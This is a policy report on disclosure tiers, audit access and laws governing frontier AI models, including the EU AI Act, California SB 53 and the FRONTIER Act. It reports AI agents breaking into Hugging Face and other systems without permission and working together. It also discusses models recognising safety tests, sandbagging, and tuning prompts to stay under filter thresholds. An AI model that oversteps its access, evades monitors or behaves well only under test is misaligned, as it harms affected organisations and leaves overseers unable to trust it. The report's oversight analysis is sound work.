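Part of the delay arises because most of the large platforms are established in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has to decide most of the applications. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* describes a process that may involve researchers, their institutions, an outside expert and a mediator, and that requires the regulator to keep monitoring access after granting it. Researchers also have trouble knowing what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that these are still highly superficial.

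Under a separate DSA provision, Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, so a company can end up vetting its own critics. Researchers have fared little better with X under this arrangement than with slow vetting by a regulator. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker of researchers' correspondence in which X had not given a single applicant direct access. Researchers chose whether to contribute, so the tracker may overrepresent bad experiences. But the Commission also found that X had made access unduly difficult, one of three findings behind a €120 million fine in December 2025. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problem, although an EU advisory board had judged the plan insufficient (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*).

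ChatGPT will come under these rules by January 2027, but they are unlikely to require disclosure of its internals. The Commission designated it as a search engine because its search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that the law allows scrutiny of how the model's design affects the information people receive. The regulation lists examples of data researchers can request, including recommendation data, results of feature tests and records of content moderation. None of these resembles activations, and nobody has yet tested whether a request for activations would succeed.

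### Placing four items

The example below sorts into tiers four items that a developer might disclose, using the evidence on usefulness and risk. It is one reasonable arrangement, and existing law does not require it.

| Item | Public | Assessors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General design, and any change that makes the model harder to monitor | The layer numbers, sizes and other details that their tests require | Full description on request |
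| Log-probabilities | Test results based on them, with margins of error | Direct access through an interface | Assessors' results, with the underlying data if someone disputes them |
| Activations on safety tests | Whether an assessor examined them, and the main findings | Access through an interface or on the developer's premises | Full findings and methods, and the power to order a repeat |
| Safeguard-classifier details | Which dangers the filters cover and how well they work overall | Design, verdicts and error rates, with thresholds and hostile prompts only for those testing the filters | Full test results, including failures, with thresholds available for inspection |

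The public can use a general description of the architecture. When GPT-6 Astra proved harder to monitor than its predecessor, outsiders argued about its design based on press reports. Disclosing that a model does some of its reasoning without writing it out would help people judge how far to trust its chain of thought, and would reveal less to competitors than exact dimensions or training methods. An assessor needs more detail. For example, she cannot request the activations of a particular layer without knowing which layers exist.

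Log-probabilities are a good candidate for wide access among assessors because they reduce the number of samples needed, and Charnock and colleagues already place them at AL2. Requiring developers to give them to every customer is harder to justify, because Carlini and colleagues used them to recover part of a model. The public has little use for the raw numbers but benefits from knowing whether a published score could be off by one point or by ten.

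The public and the regulator mostly need the findings from activations, since the raw numbers mean little without an analyst. If activations suggested that a model often recognised its safety tests, anyone relying on the test results would want to know. The regulator also needs the method, because a probe can respond to double negatives or to an instruction to lie. It should also have the power to have another assessor repeat the work, so that it doesn't have to accept the first assessor's interpretation.

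Safety filters are separate from the model's weights and activations, yet their details may be the most dangerous of the four items to publish. Someone who knows the threshold at which a filter blocks a request can adjust a prompt to stay just under it. Charnock and colleagues reserve thresholds and hostile prompts for AL3 but put the filters' general design at AL1. A scheme that kept everything inside the model secret and treated everything around it as ordinary paperwork would therefore protect the wrong information.

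### Too much secrecy

The person who assigns an item to a tier usually has more to lose from a leak than from too much caution, so a developer might withhold a 60-page report because one page lists filter thresholds. If the scheme sorts individual facts instead of whole documents, the developer can remove that page and release the rest. The allocation also gives the public some information about every item, so a developer that published nothing about its filters would clearly be breaking the rule.

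A developer who published something vague would be harder to catch, because even "We use industry-leading classifiers" technically describes a safeguard. The superficial data catalogues published under the DSA suggest that a general duty to describe things will produce vague descriptions, so a rule would have to specify which facts to disclose, such as the share of known hostile prompts that get past the safeguard. DSA coordinators must also publish a summary of each approved request and the means of access. An AI regulator could do the same and also list each item the developer withheld, with the reason.

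Assessors also need a way to respond when a developer withholds something from them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the assessor treats the refusal as evidence against the company's claim, which is called an adverse inference. An independent body would settle disputes. This discourages secrecy, but only if the assessor is independent enough to risk displeasing the company.

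### Too few people in the trusted tier

It is hard for an assessor to be impartial if the developer pays her, decides how long she has and can choose somebody else next time. When only two or three organisations have access, each has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Nobody outside the group can repeat their work, so the public has to trust the assessors much as it previously trusted the developer.

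Competent and honest teams also miss things. The team in the sandbagging game overlooked one of the two sandbaggers until it could fine-tune the models. If each team independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden fault, four teams will all miss it about 6 per cent of the time. Adding teams would help less than this in practice, because teams that use the same tools or interface tend to miss the same faults.

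Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting assessors, standardising their terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient assessor, and requiring a waiting period for people moving between a developer and an assessor. They also want a body that audits the assessors and can revoke their accreditation. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Accrediting assessors in advance would also avoid the DSA's long wait, since an assessor could start work as soon as a model was ready. But if a single office handled every application, it could become another bottleneck like the one in Ireland.

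A larger trusted tier creates more chances of a leak. Not everyone in the tier needs to see all four items, so setting access separately for each item could limit this risk. Dozens of accredited assessors could use log-probabilities through an interface that limits what it returns. A smaller number could work with activations on the developer's machines, and perhaps two teams, at least one chosen by the regulator, could see the filter thresholds.

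## What does the law already require?

The allocation in that table is only a proposal. Actual laws and bills vary a good deal in what they require of developers, and the word "transparency" in a title is a poor guide to what a law requires. We can sort them by whether the developer must publish something, give documents to officials, or let someone examine the model itself. For the Dallas prompt, a duty to publish might produce the model's score on a test of state capitals, and a duty to give officials documents might produce a description of its layers and training. Only a duty to allow examination would let an outsider look for the "Texas" step.

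Most of the law in force concerns publication and documents. The European Commission has the clearest power to examine a model, and it has started with requests for information.

### What EU developers must write down

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation and to show it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and give information about the model to businesses that build it into their own products. The only document Article 53 requires them to publish is a summary of the content they used for training.

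Annex XI requires the file for officials to include at least the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the training was meant to optimise, where the data came from and how the developer selected it, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Annex XII has a shorter list for businesses that build on the model. It also includes the architecture and number of parameters, but leaves out most of the training method and focuses on what they need to use the model properly.

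A parameter count gives the number of weights but not their values. Neither annex asks for activations or gradients. The documentation for a model like Llama 3.1 8B would record its transformer design and its roughly eight billion parameters, and an official could read all of it without learning whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin".

Developers have additional duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, they must test the model (including with hostile prompts), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Annex XI also requires them to add their testing methods and results to the file. Officials can therefore see how developers tested their models, though developers still choose the tests.

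### One form, several recipients

The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or the businesses that build on the model. The same fact can appear at two levels of detail. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while those businesses learn only which size band the model falls in. The AI Office and national authorities have to request their items, while the businesses receive theirs automatically. The code also encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

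This is a working example of tiered disclosure, but the form has no column for assessors. They appear in a separate chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

### Outside evaluators under the code

A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own staff. The developer doesn't need independent evaluators if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter requires that evaluators have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, which led Charnock and colleagues to propose their three levels of access.

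In a passage on monitoring models after release, signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought from either. They can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who avoid deliberate harm and follow the rules on when to publish findings.

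The passage gives evaluators the model's written reasoning and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the evidence on dangerous-capability tests supports providing both. It does not guarantee access to activations or gradients, so a developer could comply by providing what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. An assessor who wanted to suppress a model's internal representation that it is being tested would have to argue that the word "appropriate" covers the access needed to do so.

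Signatories then report their findings on each model to the AI Office, along with any reports from outside evaluators. They publish a summarised version only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### When the Commission can examine a model

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the Commission powers over developers whether or not they have signed the code of practice. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to provide the documentation described above and any further information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

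Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through APIs (the interfaces that let one program use another) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

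For a language model, access to the weights is deeper than access to the source code. The code specifies how to multiply the numbers, and is much the same for many models of one design. The weights contain what a model has learned about Dallas, and an official who had only the code could not run the prompt.

The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is therefore more important than the mention of source code. It is broad enough to cover an interface that returns activations, or testing at the developer's premises. It might also cover a copy of the weights, but because the means must be appropriate, the Commission would have to explain why a less risky method would not be enough. Nobody has tested these limits in court.

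Article 92 also allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't require it to, so a developer can release one model after another without any official examining their internals. Tax law works in a similar way, with most people filing a return and inspectors visiting only a few. This can work well if developers' filings contain enough to show which of them to investigate. But a model that behaves well because it recognises its tests might produce an unremarkable file.

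### Confidentiality and open models

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The officials' duty to protect a secret does not entitle the developer to withhold it from them. The EU's rules on platform data follow the same principle.

Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the files for officials or for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and even exempt developers must publish the training summary and have a copyright policy.

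This is partly reasonable, because anyone can examine a model whose weights are public. But the weights do not show how the developer selected its data or why it made its main design choices. Annex XI requires both, and the training summary provides only part of this information.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties, so it depended on what each company chose to show it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber, and the Commission welcomed the offer. The Commission also held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without reaching the point of discussing access, while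 the British AISI was already testing that model directly.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned model security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

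Press accounts tend not to separate the companies asked about training data from those asked about safety. The news site Arab48 (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. If Mondaq's breakdown is right, the Commission asked most of those companies about training data and fewer about safety. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because of their models' attacks on other companies.

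A request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The recipient answers it with documents, so the first enforcement step did not involve examining a model. The questions about external evaluations may matter a good deal for assessors, because they could show what the Commission will accept as appropriate access.

The Commission also seems to be preparing to use Article 92. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It would need these environments because a regulator that received activations or a non-refusing model would have to protect them as carefully as the developer does.

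Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing access under Article 92 as well as for poor safeguards. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

### California, New York and Illinois

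California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's heavier duties but not to SB 53. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

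A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and the large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments and state how far they used outside evaluators. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally.

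SB 53 requires a developer to disclose the role of outside evaluators, but it does not require the developer to let them or anyone else examine a model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, although having to say so may embarrass it into hiring some. A disclosure such as "external experts tested the model" does not show whether the experts saw the model's activations or only briefly used a chat interface.

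Developers may redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the statute has no routine procedure for an official to check whether a redaction was justified. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

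New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow SB 53 closely, with the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue test and requirement to publish a framework and transparency reports. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and they must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Like SB 53, RAISE gives outside auditors no right of access.

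Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists it with SB 53 and RAISE among the state frontier-safety laws the bill is meant to displace.

Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed who should do the checking. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage. A certifying body could have required access to model internals, but a developer that objected could have gone without certification or applied to a less strict body.

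AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state, which would have kept a public list of them and taken reports of misconduct. It would also have limited their freedom to take jobs with companies they had audited. These rules address auditors' dependence on the companies they audit, but the bill would not have required any company to give an auditor access.

### California's suit against OpenAI

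On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The suit apparently does not test SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses of every kind. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also describes a claim about unfair or fraudulent business practices.

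The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" practices, so a prosecutor can use it to enforce other statutes, in principle including SB 53. Accounts of the complaint describe allegations that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, but they do not mention a claim based on SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum penalty, but he also wants a court to order the company to change how it operates and give up profits.

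SB 53's definition of an incident may be one reason to look elsewhere. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days attacking another company, and nobody has reported an injury. Such an attack could qualify on other grounds, such as if a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but that would be harder to prove.

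The complaint also shows how officials can obtain information without a special AI statute. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the office had sent the company an investigative subpoena in October. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta still maintains that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI company faces the same problem. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

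### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give outside assessors the most regular access of any of these instruments. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a print dated 22 July.

The bill has three size tiers, and each carries the duties of the ones below it.

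| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it; registration; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
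| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

A company must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where no outsider has a right to check its work. If it used the model only internally, it would not have to produce a transparency report. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so the law would not automatically adjust if developers learned to train dangerous models more cheaply.

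A large developer's yearly outside auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

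The duty to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) would begin a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin.

### Would "systems" include activations?

Section 5(e) entitles an IVO to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. The section does not mention weights, activations or gradients, and the bill does not define "systems". Whether an IVO could examine a model's internals depends on how a court or the Department of Commerce reads the quoted list.

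A developer that wanted to keep its model closed could point to other parts of the bill. Section 9 lists kinds of access that states may no longer require, including "model weights, training data, source code". Section 8 lets the government suspend dangerous models and any later models trained on their "internal representations", a near-synonym for activations. The drafters evidently knew these terms and left them out of section 5(e), and American courts often treat such an omission as deliberate. The developer could also argue that an IVO assesses the company's framework, governance and safeguards, and that "systems" in a list with "records" and "personnel" means the company's computer systems.

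An IVO could answer that a language model running on a server is a computer system in the ordinary sense, and that the words "all other information" are meant to cover things the list leaves out. Section 9 even helps the IVO's case. It names kinds of access that a state might require for an audit, so the drafters seem to have considered them a normal part of auditing. The bill also treats a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident. To judge whether a developer would notice such deception, an assessor might well need more than the model's replies.

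The IVO probably has the better argument about running prompts and reading chains of thought, and a reasonable one about activations. Its argument for taking a copy of the weights is weak, because it could do nearly all its work without a copy.

More disputes would probably depend on the meaning of "reasonably necessary" than on the meaning of "systems", and the answer would vary with what the IVO was trying to find out. An IVO that wanted activations to measure a fairness gap should lose, because outputs are enough for that. If it wanted them to test whether the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, both sides would have real evidence. The IVO could cite Anthropic's own experiments on Mythos Preview, and the developer could cite the *AuditBench* results, in which the best tools for finding hidden behaviours needed no internals.

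The Department of Commerce could settle much of this without a new law. The bill directs it to set minimum requirements for assessments, and licence applicants must submit their proposed methods for approval. Once Commerce approved a plan that included probes on activations, a developer would struggle to argue that the activations were unnecessary.

The licensing rules also give an IVO reasons to ask for more access. Commerce must revoke its licence if advances in technology make its methods obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill protects a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe happens, so it would face less legal risk from injured people than a financial auditor faces from investors.

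### Security conditions and access limits

A developer may impose security and confidentiality conditions on an IVO, but they must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The developer could probably require the IVO to work on its premises or through an interface that never releases the weights. Refusing to show any activations would be hard to describe as narrowly tailored when the developer could run the IVO's probe and return the scores.

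Section 4 gives the yearly auditor less protection. The conditions it permits on the audit include limits on note-taking and copying, and they do not have to be narrowly tailored. The section also accepts more reasons for imposing them: cybersecurity, national security and public safety, as well as commercial secrets.

Section 5 leaves out those extra reasons, although the IVO is supposed to look deeper. Theft of the weights would still be covered, because the weights are a trade secret. But if the developer fears that someone at the IVO might use a non-refusing model to plan a cyberattack, no trade secret is at stake. The developer then has no clear basis in the text for a precaution that almost everyone would consider sensible. This looks like a drafting error that Congress could easily fix.

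An IVO must describe in its report any "material limitation" on its scope, access or information. This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted from every audit. A reader could then tell an IVO that examined activations and found nothing from one that was not allowed to look. The requirement also gives the developer more reason to grant access, though the bill does not go as far as the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues suggest. Commerce could also order an additional assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

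### Redactions

The IVO sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it before officials see it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy, and the public version must describe and justify what was removed.

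"Risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover a great deal, since almost everything in a safety report concerns preventing risk. A safety filter's threshold clearly qualifies, but a cautious lawyer might also redact the finding that the filter often fails. Section 5 therefore requires Commerce to review a redaction within 30 days if Commerce, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general considers it too broad. Commerce must decide whether the redaction complies with the rules, and can read the full report in private to do so.

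Journalists and researchers cannot start a review, and the IVO has no explicit right to start one, although it knows better than anyone what was redacted. The bill also exempts reports held by Commerce from freedom-of-information requests, so what the public sees would depend on whether an official chose to object.

The rules for the yearly audit are less clear. One provision gives officials access to a redacted version of the auditor's report, while another requires developers to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Together, they probably entitle Commerce to the full report, but the drafters should have made this explicit.

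### Penalties

A developer that wrongly denies access to an IVO would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A 30-day refusal could cost $30 million, and it would take 600 days to reach $600 million. The EU's limit of 3 per cent of turnover is therefore a stronger deterrent for a very large company, while the daily penalty puts more pressure on it to grant access soon. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which may be more useful than any fine to an assessor waiting to test a new model.

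A company that ignores an emergency order to stop developing or using a model faces higher penalties of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violates an order could spend up to ten years in prison.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also wider than California's. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report many of the 80 or more cases it later described to Bonta's office, most of them within 72 hours. OpenAI would have had to inform officials, but nobody would have had the right to inspect the models involved.

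### What would happen to state law

The July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, external auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53 among the clause's targets, even though that law is already in force and the clause refers to "new" obligations. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so Bonta's claims of unfair competition and public nuisance would probably survive, while SB 53's publication duties would not.

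Perversely, this version would forbid states from requiring that auditors receive access to a model or its weights, and would substitute the undefined term "systems". If Commerce read that term narrowly, no state could impose a clearer requirement.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would no longer override stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal rules would become a minimum, so a state could add an explicit right to examine activations. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard instead. Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November, so the public could not check whether she had also changed section 5(e).

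### Where the federal bill stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December on a combined package.

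The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems with little human involvement. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it, quite possibly with different wording on access.

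### The instruments compared

The table leaves out the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that creates no legal duty. "None" means the instrument creates no duty of that kind.

| Instrument | Publication | Documents for officials | Examination of the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Training summary | Technical file, on request | None | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
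| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | None | Any information needed to check compliance | By the Commission or its experts, through interfaces, source code or other means | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of safety reports, where necessary | Documentation form and full safety reports | By outside evaluators, with "appropriate" access | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
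| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incident reports and registration | None | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | None for developers who stay out | None for developers who stay out | On the certifying body's terms, if the developer seeks a certificate | Proposal for a voluntary scheme |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | State list of auditors | Auditors' enrolment details | None | Proposal |
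| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Framework, transparency reports and redacted assessments | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and full assessments | By licensed assessors, through access to "systems"; depth undefined | Pending; under revision |

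## What access do developers grant voluntarily?

Under the EU and US laws now in force, an assessor can examine a closed model against the developer's wishes only if the European Commission appoints her. Other assessors work on whatever terms the developer will accept. Those terms changed a good deal in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The usual terms

In 2025, outside assessors could typically prompt a new model for a few days before its release, and sometimes they could also read its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box work on closed models.

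In a survey reply published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with three private testing organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For its reasoning model o3, it gave assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the candidates for launch. Early checkpoints let assessors start sooner and see what changed in the final version, but they don't by themselves give assessors more access to the model's internals.

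OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists several reasons for inviting outside testers, including validating the company's safety claims and protecting against blind spots. How well testers can do either depends on what they can see and how much time they have.

METR had fairly good access when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). Through an API, it could use the final model, read the raw chain of thought, and try a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. OpenAI also updated its answers to key parts of a METR questionnaire about risk. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of its account, so readers could at least consider it.

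Other assessors had much less time than they wanted. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for assessment conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what models can do, told NPR that assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which means that an assessor who turns down a four-day test may not get to test the model at all.

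Developers' publications do little to fill the gap in access. Researchers at Stanford University compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition (Stanford CRFM, *OpenAI Transparency Report*), OpenAI scored 0 on disclosing its five largest public sources of training data and 1 on naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. The crawler's name helps website owners but is of almost no use to competitors, whereas a list of data sources would interest both competitors and assessors. Both items are outside-the-box information, so a developer could score on both without giving anyone access to its model's activations.

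### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved during the attack. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for the work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

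The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how far they worked together, and whether the benchmark they were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The team could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

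Because of these limits, a reader of the report can learn what the agents did and much about why, but not whether it is likely to happen again. METR had said shortly before that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The evidence improved as the investigation went on. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team couldn't tell from these alone how common the behaviour was, because agents that did nothing suspicious were less likely to appear in them, and it said so in its draft reports. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

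The researchers then checked the new set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts had captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. An assessor with two sets of records that ought to agree can use this method even if the developer controls the archive, though it would not reveal a gap that affected both sets.

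All the transcripts contained raw chains of thought, and the team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But the team could not prompt the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so it couldn't ask the model follow-up questions or test whether changing an instruction changed its behaviour. The team's main sources included no activations either. OpenAI said that it had encrypted and deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it. If so, giving an assessor the same access as an employee would not have helped.

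The team also needed enough computing power to analyze the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the team had AI agents read them. At the team's request, OpenAI raised its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the higher limit would cut the time for a single pass through all 1,300 from about 2 hours and 40 minutes to 16 minutes. OpenAI also had to switch off the filters that block work on hacking, which had interfered with the analysis.

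The agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. It noticed no lies but could not rule out that Sol had given a misleading account. With access to another company's model, an assessor would at least have had a second opinion, which AISI also wanted when OpenAI restricted its tools.

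OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report contained over 100 extracts from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and the team paraphrased others. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where marked. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. This information is plausibly a trade secret, but outsiders would also want to know it because the model attacked another company.

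METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with developers and worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. These concerns added to the pressure from redaction and affected METR's judgment while drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. We can't tell from the published report what a less careful or less candid team would have left out under the same pressure.

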